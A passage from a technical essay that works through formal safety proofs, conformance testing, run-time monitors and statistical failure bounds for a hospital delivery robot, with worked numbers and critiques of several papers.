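Suppose that the robot is travelling at speed v and that a person straight ahead is walking towards it at speed V. In the worst case, the robot has just decided to accelerate at rate A and cannot decide again for a time T. (The paper writes ε for this reaction time.) During T the robot covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. Braking from that speed at rate b takes a further (v + AT)²/(2b), which expands to v²/(2b) + (A/b)(vT + AT²/2). The robot's total distance is therefore

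v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

The robot needs a time of T + (v + AT)/b to stop. Meanwhile the person covers V times as much, which equals Vv/b + (A/b + 1)TV. Adding the two distances gives the separation D that the robot must have before it accelerates:

D = v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V)).

This matches the condition in the paper's passive-safety theorem. For the delivery robot, v = 1 m/s, V = 1.5 m/s, A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, so

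D = 0.25 + 0.75 + 1.5 × (0.005 + 0.25) ≈ 1.38 m.

The earlier figure of 1.25 m assumes that the robot holds its speed during the reaction time. The paper also has a refined model in which the robot checks its planned acceleration, and for zero acceleration this model gives exactly 1.25 m.

The calculation so far covers one decision on a straight line. To cover any number of decisions, Mitsch and colleagues use an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the loop. Their invariant is that a moving robot is always more than v²/(2b) + Vv/b from every person, which is 1.00 m for the delivery robot at 1 m/s. Suppose that at this speed the robot is just over 1.3825 m from someone and accelerates for the full 0.1 s. Its speed rises to 1.1 m/s, and the gap shrinks by at most 0.255 m, to just over 1.1275 m. The required distance at 1.1 m/s is 0.3025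 + 0.825 = 1.1275 m, so the invariant still holds. If the robot brakes instead, the required distance falls at least as fast as the gap can shrink. The invariant therefore holds after every decision, and the robot always stops before contact.

Curved paths introduce sines and cosines, which make exact checking undecidable. Mitsch and colleagues avoid them by storing the robot's direction as two numbers whose rates of change are simple products. They then prove that the robot stays inside a square centred on its previous position. Each side is as far from the centre as the robot would have travelled in a straight line, and a curved path cannot take it further than that. The square simplifies the arithmetic but makes the robot require more distance than necessary. If the person is diagonally ahead, it may require up to √2 times the usual distance, or about 1.96 m.

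The researchers wrote the models, formulated the safe distances and invariants, and explained by hand why the distances should work on a straight line. They then proved the theorems in KeYmaera, a theorem prover that can automatically split a problem about a whole system into problems about its parts.

These proofs do not cover the paper's numerical examples, some of which are wrong. In one example, a robot and an obstacle both move at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking at 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 s. The paper lists a passive-safety distance of 0.61 m, but its formula gives 1.70 m. The list appears to repeat the distances for stationary obstacles. An engineer who used the listed distance would leave little more than a third of the separation that the theorem requires.

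### Putting physical errors into the model

Mitsch and colleagues extend the passive-safety proof to robots with imperfect brakes and sensors. If the brakes deliver only a fraction of the commanded force, that fraction of b replaces b in the formula. With the delivery robot's brakes at 80%, or 1.6 m/s², the distance becomes

0.3125 + 0.9375 + 1.625 × 0.255 ≈ 1.66 m.

This is pessimistic because it allows the robot to accelerate at full power on a dry floor and then brake on a wet patch. An error of up to 0.1 m in the robot's estimate of its position adds 0.1 m, for a total of about 1.76 m. The paper treats the two errors in separate models, but adding them is safe because a measured gap above 1.76 m means a true gap above 1.66 m. Errors in measured speed matter less. If the speedometer may read 0.05 m/s too low, the original 1.38 m rises to about 1.45 m.

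The theorems involve no probabilities. They hold for every error within the stated limits and do not apply to larger errors. If the position error exceeds 0.1 m on at most 1 in 10,000 missions and the other assumptions always hold, the robot fails to be passively safe on at most 1 in 10,000 missions. An exact theorem can thus support a failure bound, ε, but the value of ε has to come from measurements of the sensor.

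Larger required separations make the robot slower. When someone is 0.5 m away, the basic formula lets the delivery robot accelerate only if its speed is below about 0.28 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues reduce this slowdown in two further models. One gives each obstacle its own maximum speed, so the robot can drive closer to a parked trolley than to a visitor. The other uses a person's distance from the robot's intended path. With this model, the delivery robot may keep driving at 1 m/s past anyone more than 0.9 m to the side of its path, because nobody walking at 1.5 m/s could reach the path before the robot had stopped.

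The paper also contains proofs that a safe robot can make progress. In an empty corridor, the robot can reach a stopping zone and halt inside it if its approach speed is low enough for the zone's length. At 0.5 m/s, the delivery robot needs a zone longer than about 0.11 m. For a junction with other traffic, the theorem assumes that the other party never drops below some minimum speed. If two visitors stop in the junction to talk, that assumption fails, and the robot may have to wait until they leave.

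### Loosening the formulas

Engineers can keep sines in the model if they accept a less exact answer. Gao, Kong and colleagues do this for *bounded reachability* in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014). Bounded reachability is the problem of deciding whether a hybrid system can reach an unsafe state within a limited time and a limited number of switches between modes, such as from driving to braking. No algorithm can solve this problem exactly in every case, even for simple classes of hybrid system.

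The method starts by writing the model as formulas in which every comparison has the form t > 0 or t ≥ 0, where t is a numerical expression. The *δ-weakening* of the model replaces these comparisons with t > −δ and t ≥ −δ. Every motion that satisfies the original formulas also satisfies the weakened ones, which may allow additional motions. The checking program may answer "safe" only if the original model cannot reach the unsafe state within the limits, and "δ-unsafe" only if the weakened model can reach the weakened unsafe state. When both conditions hold, the program may give either answer, so "δ-unsafe" can be a false alarm. The two answers correspond to the earlier "unsat" and "δ-sat".

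The relaxation helps because computers can often calculate real numbers only approximately. Suppose a program has to determine whether t ≥ 0 and can calculate t to any accuracy, but never exactly. If t is zero, no amount of accuracy will exclude a slightly negative value, and the program may run forever. For the relaxed question, the program calculates t with an error smaller than δ/2. If the result is at least −δ/2, then t is above −δ and the weakened formula is true. If the result is below −δ/2, then t is below zero and the original formula is false. One of these cases must hold, so the program always finishes.

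Gao and colleagues prove that, for any positive δ, an algorithm can always give one of the two answers for a hybrid system if every variable has a limited range and a computer can approximate every function in the model. Models in which the same starting state can lead to several different motions must also meet a technical condition.

### A clearance of 3 mm

The formula for D leaves no clearance in the worst case, because the robot comes to rest just as the person reaches it. Suppose the engineers add 3 mm and let the robot accelerate only if the nearest person is more than 1.3855 m away. The gap is then at least 3 mm when the modelled robot stops. If the gap is measured in metres, a collision means that it is at most 0, and the weakened condition is that it is at most δ.

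If the check loosened only this condition, a gap of 0.003 m would count as a weakened collision with δ = 0.01 but not with δ = 0.001. With δ = 0.01, the program could return "δ-unsafe", although the modelled robot touches nobody. It could also return "safe", which is true of the original model, so a "safe" result does not show that the design could withstand a disturbance of size δ. With δ = 0.001, the program would have to return "safe".

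A real check loosens every formula, and the effects add up. With δ = 0.001, the robot's position can shift by 1 mm at the start, 1 mm while it accelerates, 1 mm at the switch to braking and 1 mm while it brakes. The collision condition adds another 1 mm, and the total exceeds the clearance, so a false alarm is possible again. At δ = 0.0001, all the shifts together, including those in the speeds and in the person's position, stay well below 3 mm, so "safe" is again the only correct answer. Gao and colleagues stress that weakening applies to the description of the system and not directly to its motion. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore does not mean that the modelled robot stays within 1 mm of its original path.

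Passive safety needs care because it depends on whether the robot is moving. Weakening turns "speed above zero" into "speed above −δ", which is also true of a parked robot, so anyone who walked into one could cause a false alarm at any tolerance. Engineers can prevent this by ending the modelled run when the robot stops, or by counting the robot as moving only above some speed larger than δ.

### What dReach could check

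Gao and colleagues built the method into an open-source tool called dReach, which uses their solver dReal to decide the relaxed formulas. They reported 19 runs on models of a heart rhythm disorder, prostate cancer treatment, an electronic oscillator, a bouncing ball and a quadcopter. The quadcopter runs used δ = 0.01 and up to 68 differential equations, and each took less than 14 seconds. Reducing δ from 0.005 to 0.002 in the cancer model increased the time only from 346 to 363 seconds. The number of switches had a larger effect on the time, which rose from about 10 to 135 seconds in one heart model when the switches increased from 7 to 23.

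dReach also failed on a system of only three equations, which another program, Flow*, handled efficiently. The failure came from the software package dReach used to bound the solutions of differential equations. A different package might solve this case, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The 2014 runs involved at most 23 switches. If every decision by the delivery robot's controller counts as a switch, 23 of them cover 2.3 s. That is long enough for an emergency stop, which takes 0.65 s in the worst case, but a five-minute mission has 3,000 decisions. The invariant in the KeYmaera proof covers any number of decisions, but someone had to find it first, whereas dReach can search for a collision without an invariant.

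### Does impossibility at zero error carry over?

δ-complete analysis makes an unsolvable problem solvable by allowing a positive error, however small. But in the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) presents several impossibility results for perfectly safe AI systems and claims that, under general conditions, they still hold when developers allow some error. If this were true of robots, bounded guarantees could be as unattainable as absolute ones.

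Yao states the claim as a theorem about systems with adjustable settings, such as the weights of a neural network. Each system has an error, and the ε-safe systems are those whose error is at most ε. The theorem starts from a proof that the perfectly safe systems have measure zero, which means that they take up no volume in the space of all settings, just as a single point takes up no length on a line. It has four conditions:

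- The original proof must not depend on the special value of zero error.
- Every set and function in the proof must be measurable, a technical requirement for talking about volumes.
- The error must change continuously with the settings.
- The original proof must show that almost all settings are unsafe.

The theorem concludes that the ε-safe systems also have measure zero, for every ε above zero.

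This conclusion cannot be correct. If the error is a probability, as in one of Yao's definitions, every system has an error of at most 1. With ε = 1, the theorem would then imply that all possible systems together have zero volume.

For a smaller example of the problem, suppose that a controller has a single dial that runs from 0 to 1, and that its probability of failure equals the setting. Only the setting 0 is perfectly safe, and it takes up no length on the dial. But the settings that fail at most 1 time in 1,000 take up a thousandth of the dial, and an engineer can choose one of them. This example meets the last three conditions. It may not meet the first if that condition means that the original proof must already work for every positive ε, but the condition would then assume what the theorem is supposed to prove.

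In the proof, Yao wrongly asserts that every ε-safe system also meets a stricter error level, smaller than ε. A robot that fails on at most 1 in 1,000 missions may still fail on more than 1 in 2,000. Yao also cites a "Lemma A.3" that is not in the preprint.

The preprint gives a separate argument that checking safety remains hard when some error is allowed. It describes a system that takes m yes-or-no values as input and behaves unsafely whenever they make a certain logical formula false. Proving the system perfectly safe means showing that the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. A system that is not perfectly safe fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so a tolerance smaller than 1 in 2ᵐ still requires perfect safety, and the problem is as hard as before.

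The argument applies only to tolerances that small. For the hospital's bound of 1 in 1,000, m can be at most 9, and a computer can try all 512 inputs in an instant. Yao claims that a tolerance of one in a billion falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system, but the region shrinks as m grows, and one in a billion lies outside it once m reaches 30. For larger m, it can still be hard to decide exactly whether a failure rate is above or below a threshold. But the hospital only needs an estimate with a stated confidence level, and the number of random trials this takes does not depend on m.

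Part of the confusion comes from the symbol ε, which Yao uses for two different quantities. In one definition it is the failure bound, meaning the share of inputs on which a system behaves unsafely. In the other it is a radius, and a system is "ε-robustly safe" if it remains safe when any input shifts by less than ε. A larger failure bound makes the requirement easier to meet, but a larger radius makes it harder. If no system is safe at radius zero, none is safe at a larger radius either, but this does not rule out a system that is safe enough when occasional failures are allowed.

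The numerical tolerance δ is different from both, so the decidability of δ-relaxed reachability does not by itself refute a theorem about failure rates. But it is a counterexample to the broader idea that impossibility results generally still hold when a small error is allowed.

Some impossibility results still hold when a small failure rate is allowed. Rice's theorem applies to "fails on at most 1 in 1,000 missions" as well as to "never fails", because both are non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour. Other results hold only when the allowed failure rate is low enough. The linen trolley example rules out a failure bound below 0.002 per passage for a robot that always passes at full speed, but not a bound of 0.003.

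## Connecting the proof to the machine

A hospital can apply a proof about a modelled delivery robot to the real one only after someone has measured how closely the two agree. Those measurements cover a limited number of runs, so the conclusion about the real robot is less certain than the proof. If the proof shows that the modelled robot never does something, the hospital can conclude only that the real robot does it at most at a stated rate, under conditions like those of the tests.

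### The transfer rule

Suppose the real robot always stays within a distance d of the modelled robot, and the proof shows that the modelled robot always stays more than d away from every forbidden state. Then the real robot never enters a forbidden state. If it did, the modelled robot would be within d of a forbidden state at that moment, which contradicts the proof.

Engineers have to compare the real robot with the modelled one at the same moments, after the same commands and from the same starting point. They must compare every quantity that defines a forbidden state. Passive safety forbids contact while the robot is moving, so its speed matters as well as its position. Suppose the real robot stays within 0.05 m of the modelled position but comes to rest up to 0.05 s later. The proof allows contact as soon as the modelled robot is at rest, when the real one may still be rolling. A person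 walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.075 m in that time. The engineers must therefore add both distances, 0.125 m in total, to the separation of 1.38 m from the passive-safety proof, which gives about 1.51 m.

The alternative is to put the measured error into the model, as Mitsch and colleagues did with weak brakes, and prove the property again. The proof then covers the error, so nobody needs to subtract d from the clearance. Most research on matching models to robots takes this approach.

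### Measuring conformance

*Conformance* is the measured agreement between a model's behaviour and the machine's. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) defines one form of it for physical machines, *reachset conformance*. Engineers run a series of test cases, each with a known starting state and known commands, and measure the robot's outputs. For each case they also compute the model's reachable set at each moment, which contains every output the model allows then. The model is reachset conformant if every measurement lies inside the reachable set for the moment it was taken.

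If a measurement lies outside the model's reachable set, the engineers enlarge the errors that the model allows until the set contains it. They also want the sets to be as small as possible, because a robot that might be anywhere within half a metre has to keep half a metre more clearance. Liu and colleagues therefore use optimisation to find the model with the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the measurements. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends the idea to robots that touch things. Its models have separate error sets for each mode of motion and for each switch between modes, since a robot arm behaves differently once it is pressing on a surface.

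Liu and colleagues describe earlier work on robot arms in which researchers excluded measurements as outliers when they lay too far from what the others implied. This may be reasonable if a sensor has failed. But if the outlier is a real skid on a wet floor, which is what the hospital most needs to know about, a model fitted without it will have a distance margin that is too small.

Stricter kinds of conformance carry over more properties. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three:

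| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What carries over to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each measured output, taken moment by moment | Claims that the machine never produces certain outputs |
| Trace conformance | The whole sequence of outputs in a run | Claims about the order of outputs, such as "eventually" |
| Simulation conformance | The sequence of outputs and internal states | Claims about internal states as well |

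For example, suppose the delivery robot's model allows a fixed steering error, with the robot driving either 2 cm to the left or 2 cm to the right of its line for the whole run. A real robot that starts on the left and ends on the right passes the reachset test, because both positions are possible at every moment, but fails the trace test, because no single run of the model changes sides. Reachset conformance is enough for passive safety if the engineers treat the robot's speed and its distance from people as one combined output. If they checked each separately, they could miss an unsafe combination of the two. The requirement that the robot eventually deliver its load needs trace conformance.

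### Why the margin is an estimate

All three relations, strictly defined, must hold in every situation in which the machine might operate. Lützow and colleagues point out that nobody can certify this from finite data, so they bound the probability that the fitted model will fail to reproduce the next run. With n measured runs and k error sizes that the method adjusts, the model reproduces at least 1 − k/(n + 1) of new runs, on average over the data sets that the engineers might have collected.

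A second formula gives a failure bound ε with a confidence level. For a simulated pendulum with five adjustable error sizes, 500 measured runs are enough to establish, with confidence above 99.9999%, that the model reproduces at least 95% of new runs. Raising that share to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. By the same formula, showing that a model of a delivery robot with five adjustable error sizes reproduces at least 99.9% of new missions would take more than 9,000 test missions, even at 95% confidence.

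The researchers tested the formulas by fitting the pendulum model 2,400 times to fresh simulated data. The share of new runs that the model reproduced fell below the 99%-confidence bound 5 times, and up to 24 would have been acceptable. The simulated pendulum that stood in for the real one was 5% longer than the modelled one, so the method also worked with a model that had a known error.

The formulas assume that the measured runs and future runs are independent samples from the same conditions. If engineers design difficult tests, the bound applies to runs like those tests, which may be more or less common on the ward than in testing. A hundred emergency stops on one dry afternoon give less information than a hundred independent stops, because they share a floor, a battery charge and a set of tyres.

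The paper's hardware data, recorded from a six-joint KUKA industrial arm, shows how narrow such a claim can be. Lützow and colleagues smooth the recorded signals, keep one reading every 0.1 s, and state that the guarantees refer to these filtered signals. Each test case is a window of five readings taken at random from 34 recorded trajectories, so the bound applies to further half-second windows from the same collection of movements. It does not cover a jolt that the filter removes, or a task that the arm never performed during recording. Before buying a delivery robot on such evidence, the hospital would want to know whether the filter had hidden any sudden swerves.

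### Checking assumptions during operation

Conformance tests usually take place before a robot enters service, but its brakes wear and the floor gets wet afterwards. A run-time monitor can check whether the robot still matches the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed a method called *ModelPlex* that derives monitors from models in differential dynamic logic, the language of the passive-safety proof. It turns the model into formulas that a computer can evaluate from sensor readings, and it proves that these formulas agree with the model. The delivery robot could use such monitors in every 0.1 s cycle:

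1. The route planner proposes an acceleration, and a *controller monitor* checks whether the model permits it. If the robot is travelling at 1 m/s with a person 1.30 m away, the basic model permits only braking, so the monitor replaces any other command.
2. The robot moves for 0.1 s, and a *model monitor* compares the readings from before and after. Braking at 2 m/s² should have reduced the speed from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s. If the robot is still travelling at 0.9 m/s, its brakes are working at half the modelled rate. If a person has moved 0.30 m, that person is running at 3 m/s.
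3. If a check fails, the robot switches to a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

A model monitor detects a departure from the model only after it has happened. ModelPlex therefore also has a *prediction monitor*, which checks whether the robot would still be safe at the next cycle if its motion departed from the model by up to a stated amount. As long as all the checks succeed and the sensor readings are correct, the safety theorem applies to what the real robot is doing.

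The monitors cannot give the robot more room to stop. On a floor that halves the braking rate, a robot that starts braking 1.38 m from someone walking towards it cannot stop in time. A model monitor could detect the weak braking within a tenth of a second, but the same wheels and floor would limit the emergency stop. The prediction monitor helps only if its designers allowed for braking that weak. A monitor also can't detect an obstacle that the sensors miss. If the laser scanner's beam passes through a glass door, the readings may fit the model until the robot hits the glass.

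Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a simpler monitor for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. An ordinary navigation program drives the robot. A separate program, called a safety instrumented function, reads the laser scanner and requests a stop when any obstacle is less than 5 cm away. A third program passes on the navigation commands, or commands zero speed if there is a stop request. The researchers proved that once the safety program records that an obstacle is too close, it always eventually records that the robot has stopped, and that the third program always gives a stop request priority over navigation.

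The written requirement was that the robot stop immediately, but the verification tool could not express a deadline, so the proved property uses "eventually", which sets no time limit. The proof is also about the program's beliefs, meaning the facts it has stored. In the published code, the program adds the belief that the robot has stopped directly after issuing the stop command, without waiting for a speed reading. The property could therefore be true while the wheels were still turning. Benjumea and colleagues leave the processing of sensor data outside the proof. In their prototype, the safety program and the navigation program share a scanner and a computer, so one broken scanner could disable both.

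They also tested the robot in a laboratory with cones and barrels, moving some into its path as it drove. It stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. These tests cover part of what the proof omits, but only for the speeds and obstacles in that laboratory. The delivery robot could not use the same threshold at 1 m/s because it needs 0.35 m to stop. To stop within 5 cm of a stationary obstacle, it could travel at no more than about 0.29 m/s. The researchers add that stopping may itself be unsafe if the robot comes to rest beside a hazard.

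Another kind of monitor checks a command before the robot receives it. Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, use one with a four-legged robot that has a camera and a small robot car without one. A language model proposes an action, and a separate program computes everywhere the robot could go while carrying it out. The program approves the command only if this whole region avoids obstacles, stays inside a safe corridor and keeps clear of the other robot. Otherwise the robot holds its position or stops.

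The check depends on how large the program makes the obstacles. Dwedar and colleagues enlarge them by a margin with separate parts for errors in the robot's estimated position, errors in perception and delays in communication, plus a further allowance. If the delivery robot received a person's position from a corridor camera 0.2 s late, the person could already be 0.3 m closer. The margin is therefore another physical assumption that someone has to measure.

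### Perception contracts

A robot that recognises people with a camera usually relies on a neural network, which is hard to verify because nobody can write down mathematically which images contain a person. Sayan Mitra's research group at the University of Illinois avoids this problem with *perception contracts*. A contract specifies how far the network's estimate may be from the truth in each situation. The proof then covers any perception system that satisfies the contract, without needing a mathematical description of the images.

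For the delivery robot, a contract could allow an error of 0.1 m in the distance to anyone within 2 m, and 0.3 m for people further away. The argument for safety then consists of a proof that the robot remains passively safe whenever the estimates stay within these limits, and measurements of how often they do. The measurements compare the network's output with the true distances in a large set of recorded scenes.

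The contract's error limits must be loose enough for the network to meet them nearly always, but tight enough that the proof doesn't fail or require the robot to move very slowly. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) work out which errors the safety proof can tolerate, then use a finite set of images to learn a contract within those limits. They applied the method to an electric vehicle that follows a lane and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. In both tasks, each image has a clear correct answer, which is the vehicle's position relative to the lane or row. In a hospital corridor, a network can also miss a person altogether, and a contract about distance errors must treat that as a violation.

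Suppose the network satisfies the contract in 99.9% of images. At 10 images a second, a three-second encounter contains 30 images, so the contract could fail at least once in up to 3% of encounters, or fewer if failures cluster. For example, the network may miss a nurse in a white uniform against a white wall in all 30 images, but never miss most other people. The average failure rate is then low even though one group of staff faces most of the risk. The hospital should ask for the failure rate per encounter, and for separate rates in visual conditions likely to cause errors.

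### When people walk faster than the model allows

Suppose engineers time people in the ward corridors and find a mean walking speed of 1.1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. They set the model's limit at the mean plus two standard deviations, which is 1.5 m/s. If walking speeds follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people walk faster than this, so about 2.3% of encounters fall outside the proof.

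The 2.3% is an upper bound on the share of encounters that end in a collision while the robot is moving, provided that every other assumption holds. The real rate may be lower, because a fast walker may be heading away from the robot or may step aside, and the robot may already have stopped. If 1 in 50 encounters with fast walkers led to contact with a moving robot, the rate would be about 0.05% of all encounters. The proof does not cover encounters with fast walkers, so finding the real rate takes trials or service records.

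The share of encounters outside the proof still matters, because the chance of at least one such encounter grows over a mission. If the robot meets 20 people and their speeds are independent, the chance that at least one of them exceeds the limit is about 37%. A hospital that read "proved safe for people walking at up to 1.5 m/s" might not expect more than a third of missions to include someone faster.

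The engineers could raise the limit. To keep the chance of meeting a faster person below 1 in 1,000 per mission, they need a rate of at most 1 in 20,000 per encounter. Under the normal distribution, this requires a limit of about 1.88 m/s, which increases the separation in the passive-safety formula from 1.38 m to about 1.63 m. In theory, the rate falls by a factor of more than 400 with only about 0.25 m of extra separation.

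The calculation relies on the upper tail of the distribution, where the engineers have the least data. Very few of the people they timed will have been close to 1.88 m/s, and hospital staff sometimes run. If 1 in 200 encounters involves someone running at 3 m/s, at least 0.5% of encounters exceed the limit, whatever the normal distribution predicts for the walkers. The original 2.3% also depends on the distribution being normal. If the engineers know only the mean and standard deviation, as many as 20% of people could be at or above the limit. They would do better to count how many people exceed a proposed limit, including at times when an emergency team is on its way.

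### Combining the bounds

The delivery robot's proof relies on several assumptions, each with its own probability of failure. If the robot is safe whenever all of them hold, a violation can occur only when at least one fails. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of their probabilities of failure, whether or not the failures are independent.

The rule lets engineers divide a failure bound among the assumptions. A bound of 1 in 1,000 per mission could consist of these parts, with figures chosen for illustration:

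| Assumption | Evidence | Permitted failures per 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays within its distance and timing margins | Recorded test runs | 2 |
| The sensors keep to the perception contract | Comparison with true positions | 3 |
| Nobody moves faster than the speed limit in the model | Speeds timed in the corridors | 5 |
| All three hold | The three together | 10 |

All the rates must use the same unit, so the engineers have to convert a perception rate per image or a speed rate per encounter before adding it to the others. They also add the chances that each bound is wrong. If each of the three bounds comes from a method that is correct 95% of the time, all three are correct at least 85% of the time. To claim 95% confidence in the total, the engineers need about 98.3% confidence in each bound.

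In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of arithmetic to a care-home robot that plans its work with a language model. They divide its safety into three layers: whether the plan is permitted, whether conditions in the building are suitable, and whether the robot moves safely. They give the layers illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If the layers fail independently, all three succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.79. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability that at least one layer fails is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, so all three succeed with probability at least 0.77.

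Assuming independence changes the result by less than two percentage points here. The assumption would matter more if the hospital wanted to claim a higher figure. The probability of success is at best 0.90, which requires the other two layers to fail only when the weakest one does. Improving the strong layers achieves little when one layer is weak. Bensalem and colleagues calculate that if the middle layer drops to 0.75, the guaranteed minimum is 0.73 even with the other two at 0.99.

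They also propose a tighter minimum that uses the probability that two layers fail together, but this formula is wrong. It gives 0.830 for their example, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826 that they calculate from the same figures. The formula adds back the overlap between each pair of failures but does not subtract the cases in which all three layers fail, so it gives a maximum instead of a minimum. The difference is small in this example, but a hospital that used the formula would overstate the robot's safety.

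A more reliable way to improve on 0.77 is to measure each layer on the cases that the earlier layers passed. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the exact overall probability without assuming independence. This method takes more data, and the engineers have to measure again if they change an earlier layer, because different cases will then reach the later ones.

### From possible inputs to visited states

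Some verification methods bound the share of possible inputs for which a controller is unsafe, but the hospital needs to know how often the robot will receive those inputs. A controller that is unsafe for 0.5% of possible scanner readings could be unsafe almost all the time if almost all the readings in the ward fall within that 0.5%.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) derive a bound that connects the proof to the machine. They divide a robot's controller into a large neural network, which interprets images and instructions, and a small one, which reads the safety sensors and chooses the action. A verifier examines only the small network and marks out a certified region of its inputs. Because the verifier works by sampling, it can only bound how much of that region is unsafe. In most of the experiments, the target was at most 0.5%, with 99.99% confidence.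 Outside the certified region, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

The bound on the rate of violations is

violation rate ≤ ρ × K × M,

where ρ is the unsafe share of the certified region, M is the certified share of all inputs, and K is the *peak density*. K measures how strongly the robot's time concentrates on its most frequent inputs, and it equals 1 if the robot encounters all inputs equally often. The reasoning is short. The unsafe part of the certified region has a volume of at most ρ × M, and the robot spends at most K units of its time per unit of volume there. The proof counts only violations inside the certified region, so it assumes that the shield prevents all the others.

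In the simulated indoor task with the researchers' own controller, M was 78.9%. With ρ = 0.5% and K = 1, the bound is about 0.39% of time steps. An episode can last 500 steps, so even in this best case the bound allows an average of about two violations per full-length episode. Real robots do not encounter all inputs equally often. The robot in this task had 11 distance readings, and if each stayed within half of its possible range, K would be at least 2¹¹ = 2,048. The bound would then be at least about 8, which is useless to the hospital because no rate can exceed 1.

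The proposition is correct, but it is useful only if someone can show that K is small. That is difficult when the robot has many sensors, and K can change when the robot moves to a new building. A hospital could get a more direct answer by recording its robot's inputs and estimating how often they fall in unsafe regions.

Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the controller on a real wheeled robot, with 77.1% of inputs certified and the verifier's confidence level lowered to 97.6%. In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot had no collisions. Without the shield, it collided in 27.8% of episodes. It completed its task 61.1% of the time in both cases. This is good evidence that the shield prevents collisions, but 18 episodes are far too few to support a bound like 1 in 1,000. The researchers say the verified shield preserves the safety guarantees on the hardware as long as the sensors are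 properly calibrated, so the calibration also has to be checked.

### Bounded crash risk in cars

The same combination of a proof and measured rates could apply to self-driving cars. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The rules define a safe distance for each situation and require a car to respond properly when the distance becomes too short. As with the proofs by Mitsch and colleagues, the aim is that a car following the rules never causes a crash, although other drivers may still hit it.

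For a car following another in the same lane, RSS considers the worst case that its assumptions allow. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at rate B. The car behind accelerates at rate A during its reaction time T and then brakes at a rate of at least b. With speeds v for the rear car and w for the front one, the safe distance is

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it brakes. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with T = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 m. The main difference from the delivery robot's formula is that the front car is moving away, which reduces the required distance, whereas a person may walk towards the robot.

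AI safety researcher David Manheim has argued that a bound on crash risk is a realistic goal for cars. The rules of RSS show how such an argument could work. A proof establishes that the car does not crash while certain assumptions hold, and measurements bound how often they fail. This is plausible on a motorway, because the main assumptions concern braking rates, reaction times and sensors, all of which manufacturers can measure. They can also count how often other drivers do something the rules exclude, such as cutting in too closely. Adding the rates at which the assumptions fail gives a bound on crashes, including those that are another driver's fault.

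One objection to this argument is that pedestrians do not fit the assumptions. They can step into the road without warning, often from behind a parked van, and no traffic rule determines when. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 19 m to stop. A proof might show that the pedestrian was to blame, but the pedestrian would still be injured. A guarantee about blame is therefore a poor substitute for a bound on injuries, particularly when the pedestrians who break the assumptions include children.

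The objection rules out an absolute guarantee, but a bounded one can account for pedestrians with another measured rate. That rate may be high on some streets and close to zero on others, so a manufacturer that measured it on quiet roads could not use the result on a street outside a school.

Driving more slowly also makes the bound depend less on what pedestrians do. At 30 km/h the same car stops in about 8.5 m, so it would stop before reaching the pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead. Manheim's argument is strongest where manufacturers accept restrictions like this instead of expecting a car to pass hidden pavements at full speed. On a street lined with parked cars, the manufacturer or the regulator has to choose between slower traffic and a higher bound on the number of people hit.

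## What trials can establish

In a trial, engineers run the complete robot on real or simulated missions and count the violations. On real hardware, this tests the sensors, brakes and software together, including faults nobody thought to model. The count gives a failure bound, ε, for missions like those in the trial. Establishing a small bound takes far more missions than most laboratories run. The bound can be wrong if the testers stop when the count looks favourable, or if different people later use the corridor.

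### Counting clean runs

Suppose the delivery robot completes n missions without touching anyone while it is moving. If the missions are independent and each has the same probability p of a violation, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The failure bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to β:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = β, so ε = 1 − β^(1/n).

With β = 0.05, a robot whose true failure rate is above ε would get through all the trials less than 5% of the time without failing, so the bound has 95% confidence.

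| Clean missions | Failure bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 108 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large n, the 95% confidence bound is roughly 3/n. Establishing the delivery robot's illustrative bound of 1 in 1,000 per mission takes 2,995 clean missions, or 60 days at 50 missions a day. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds fewer missions, bringing the total for the 1 in 1,000 bound to 4,603.

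If k of the n missions end in a violation, the bound is the value of ε for which

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β, summing from i = 0 to k.

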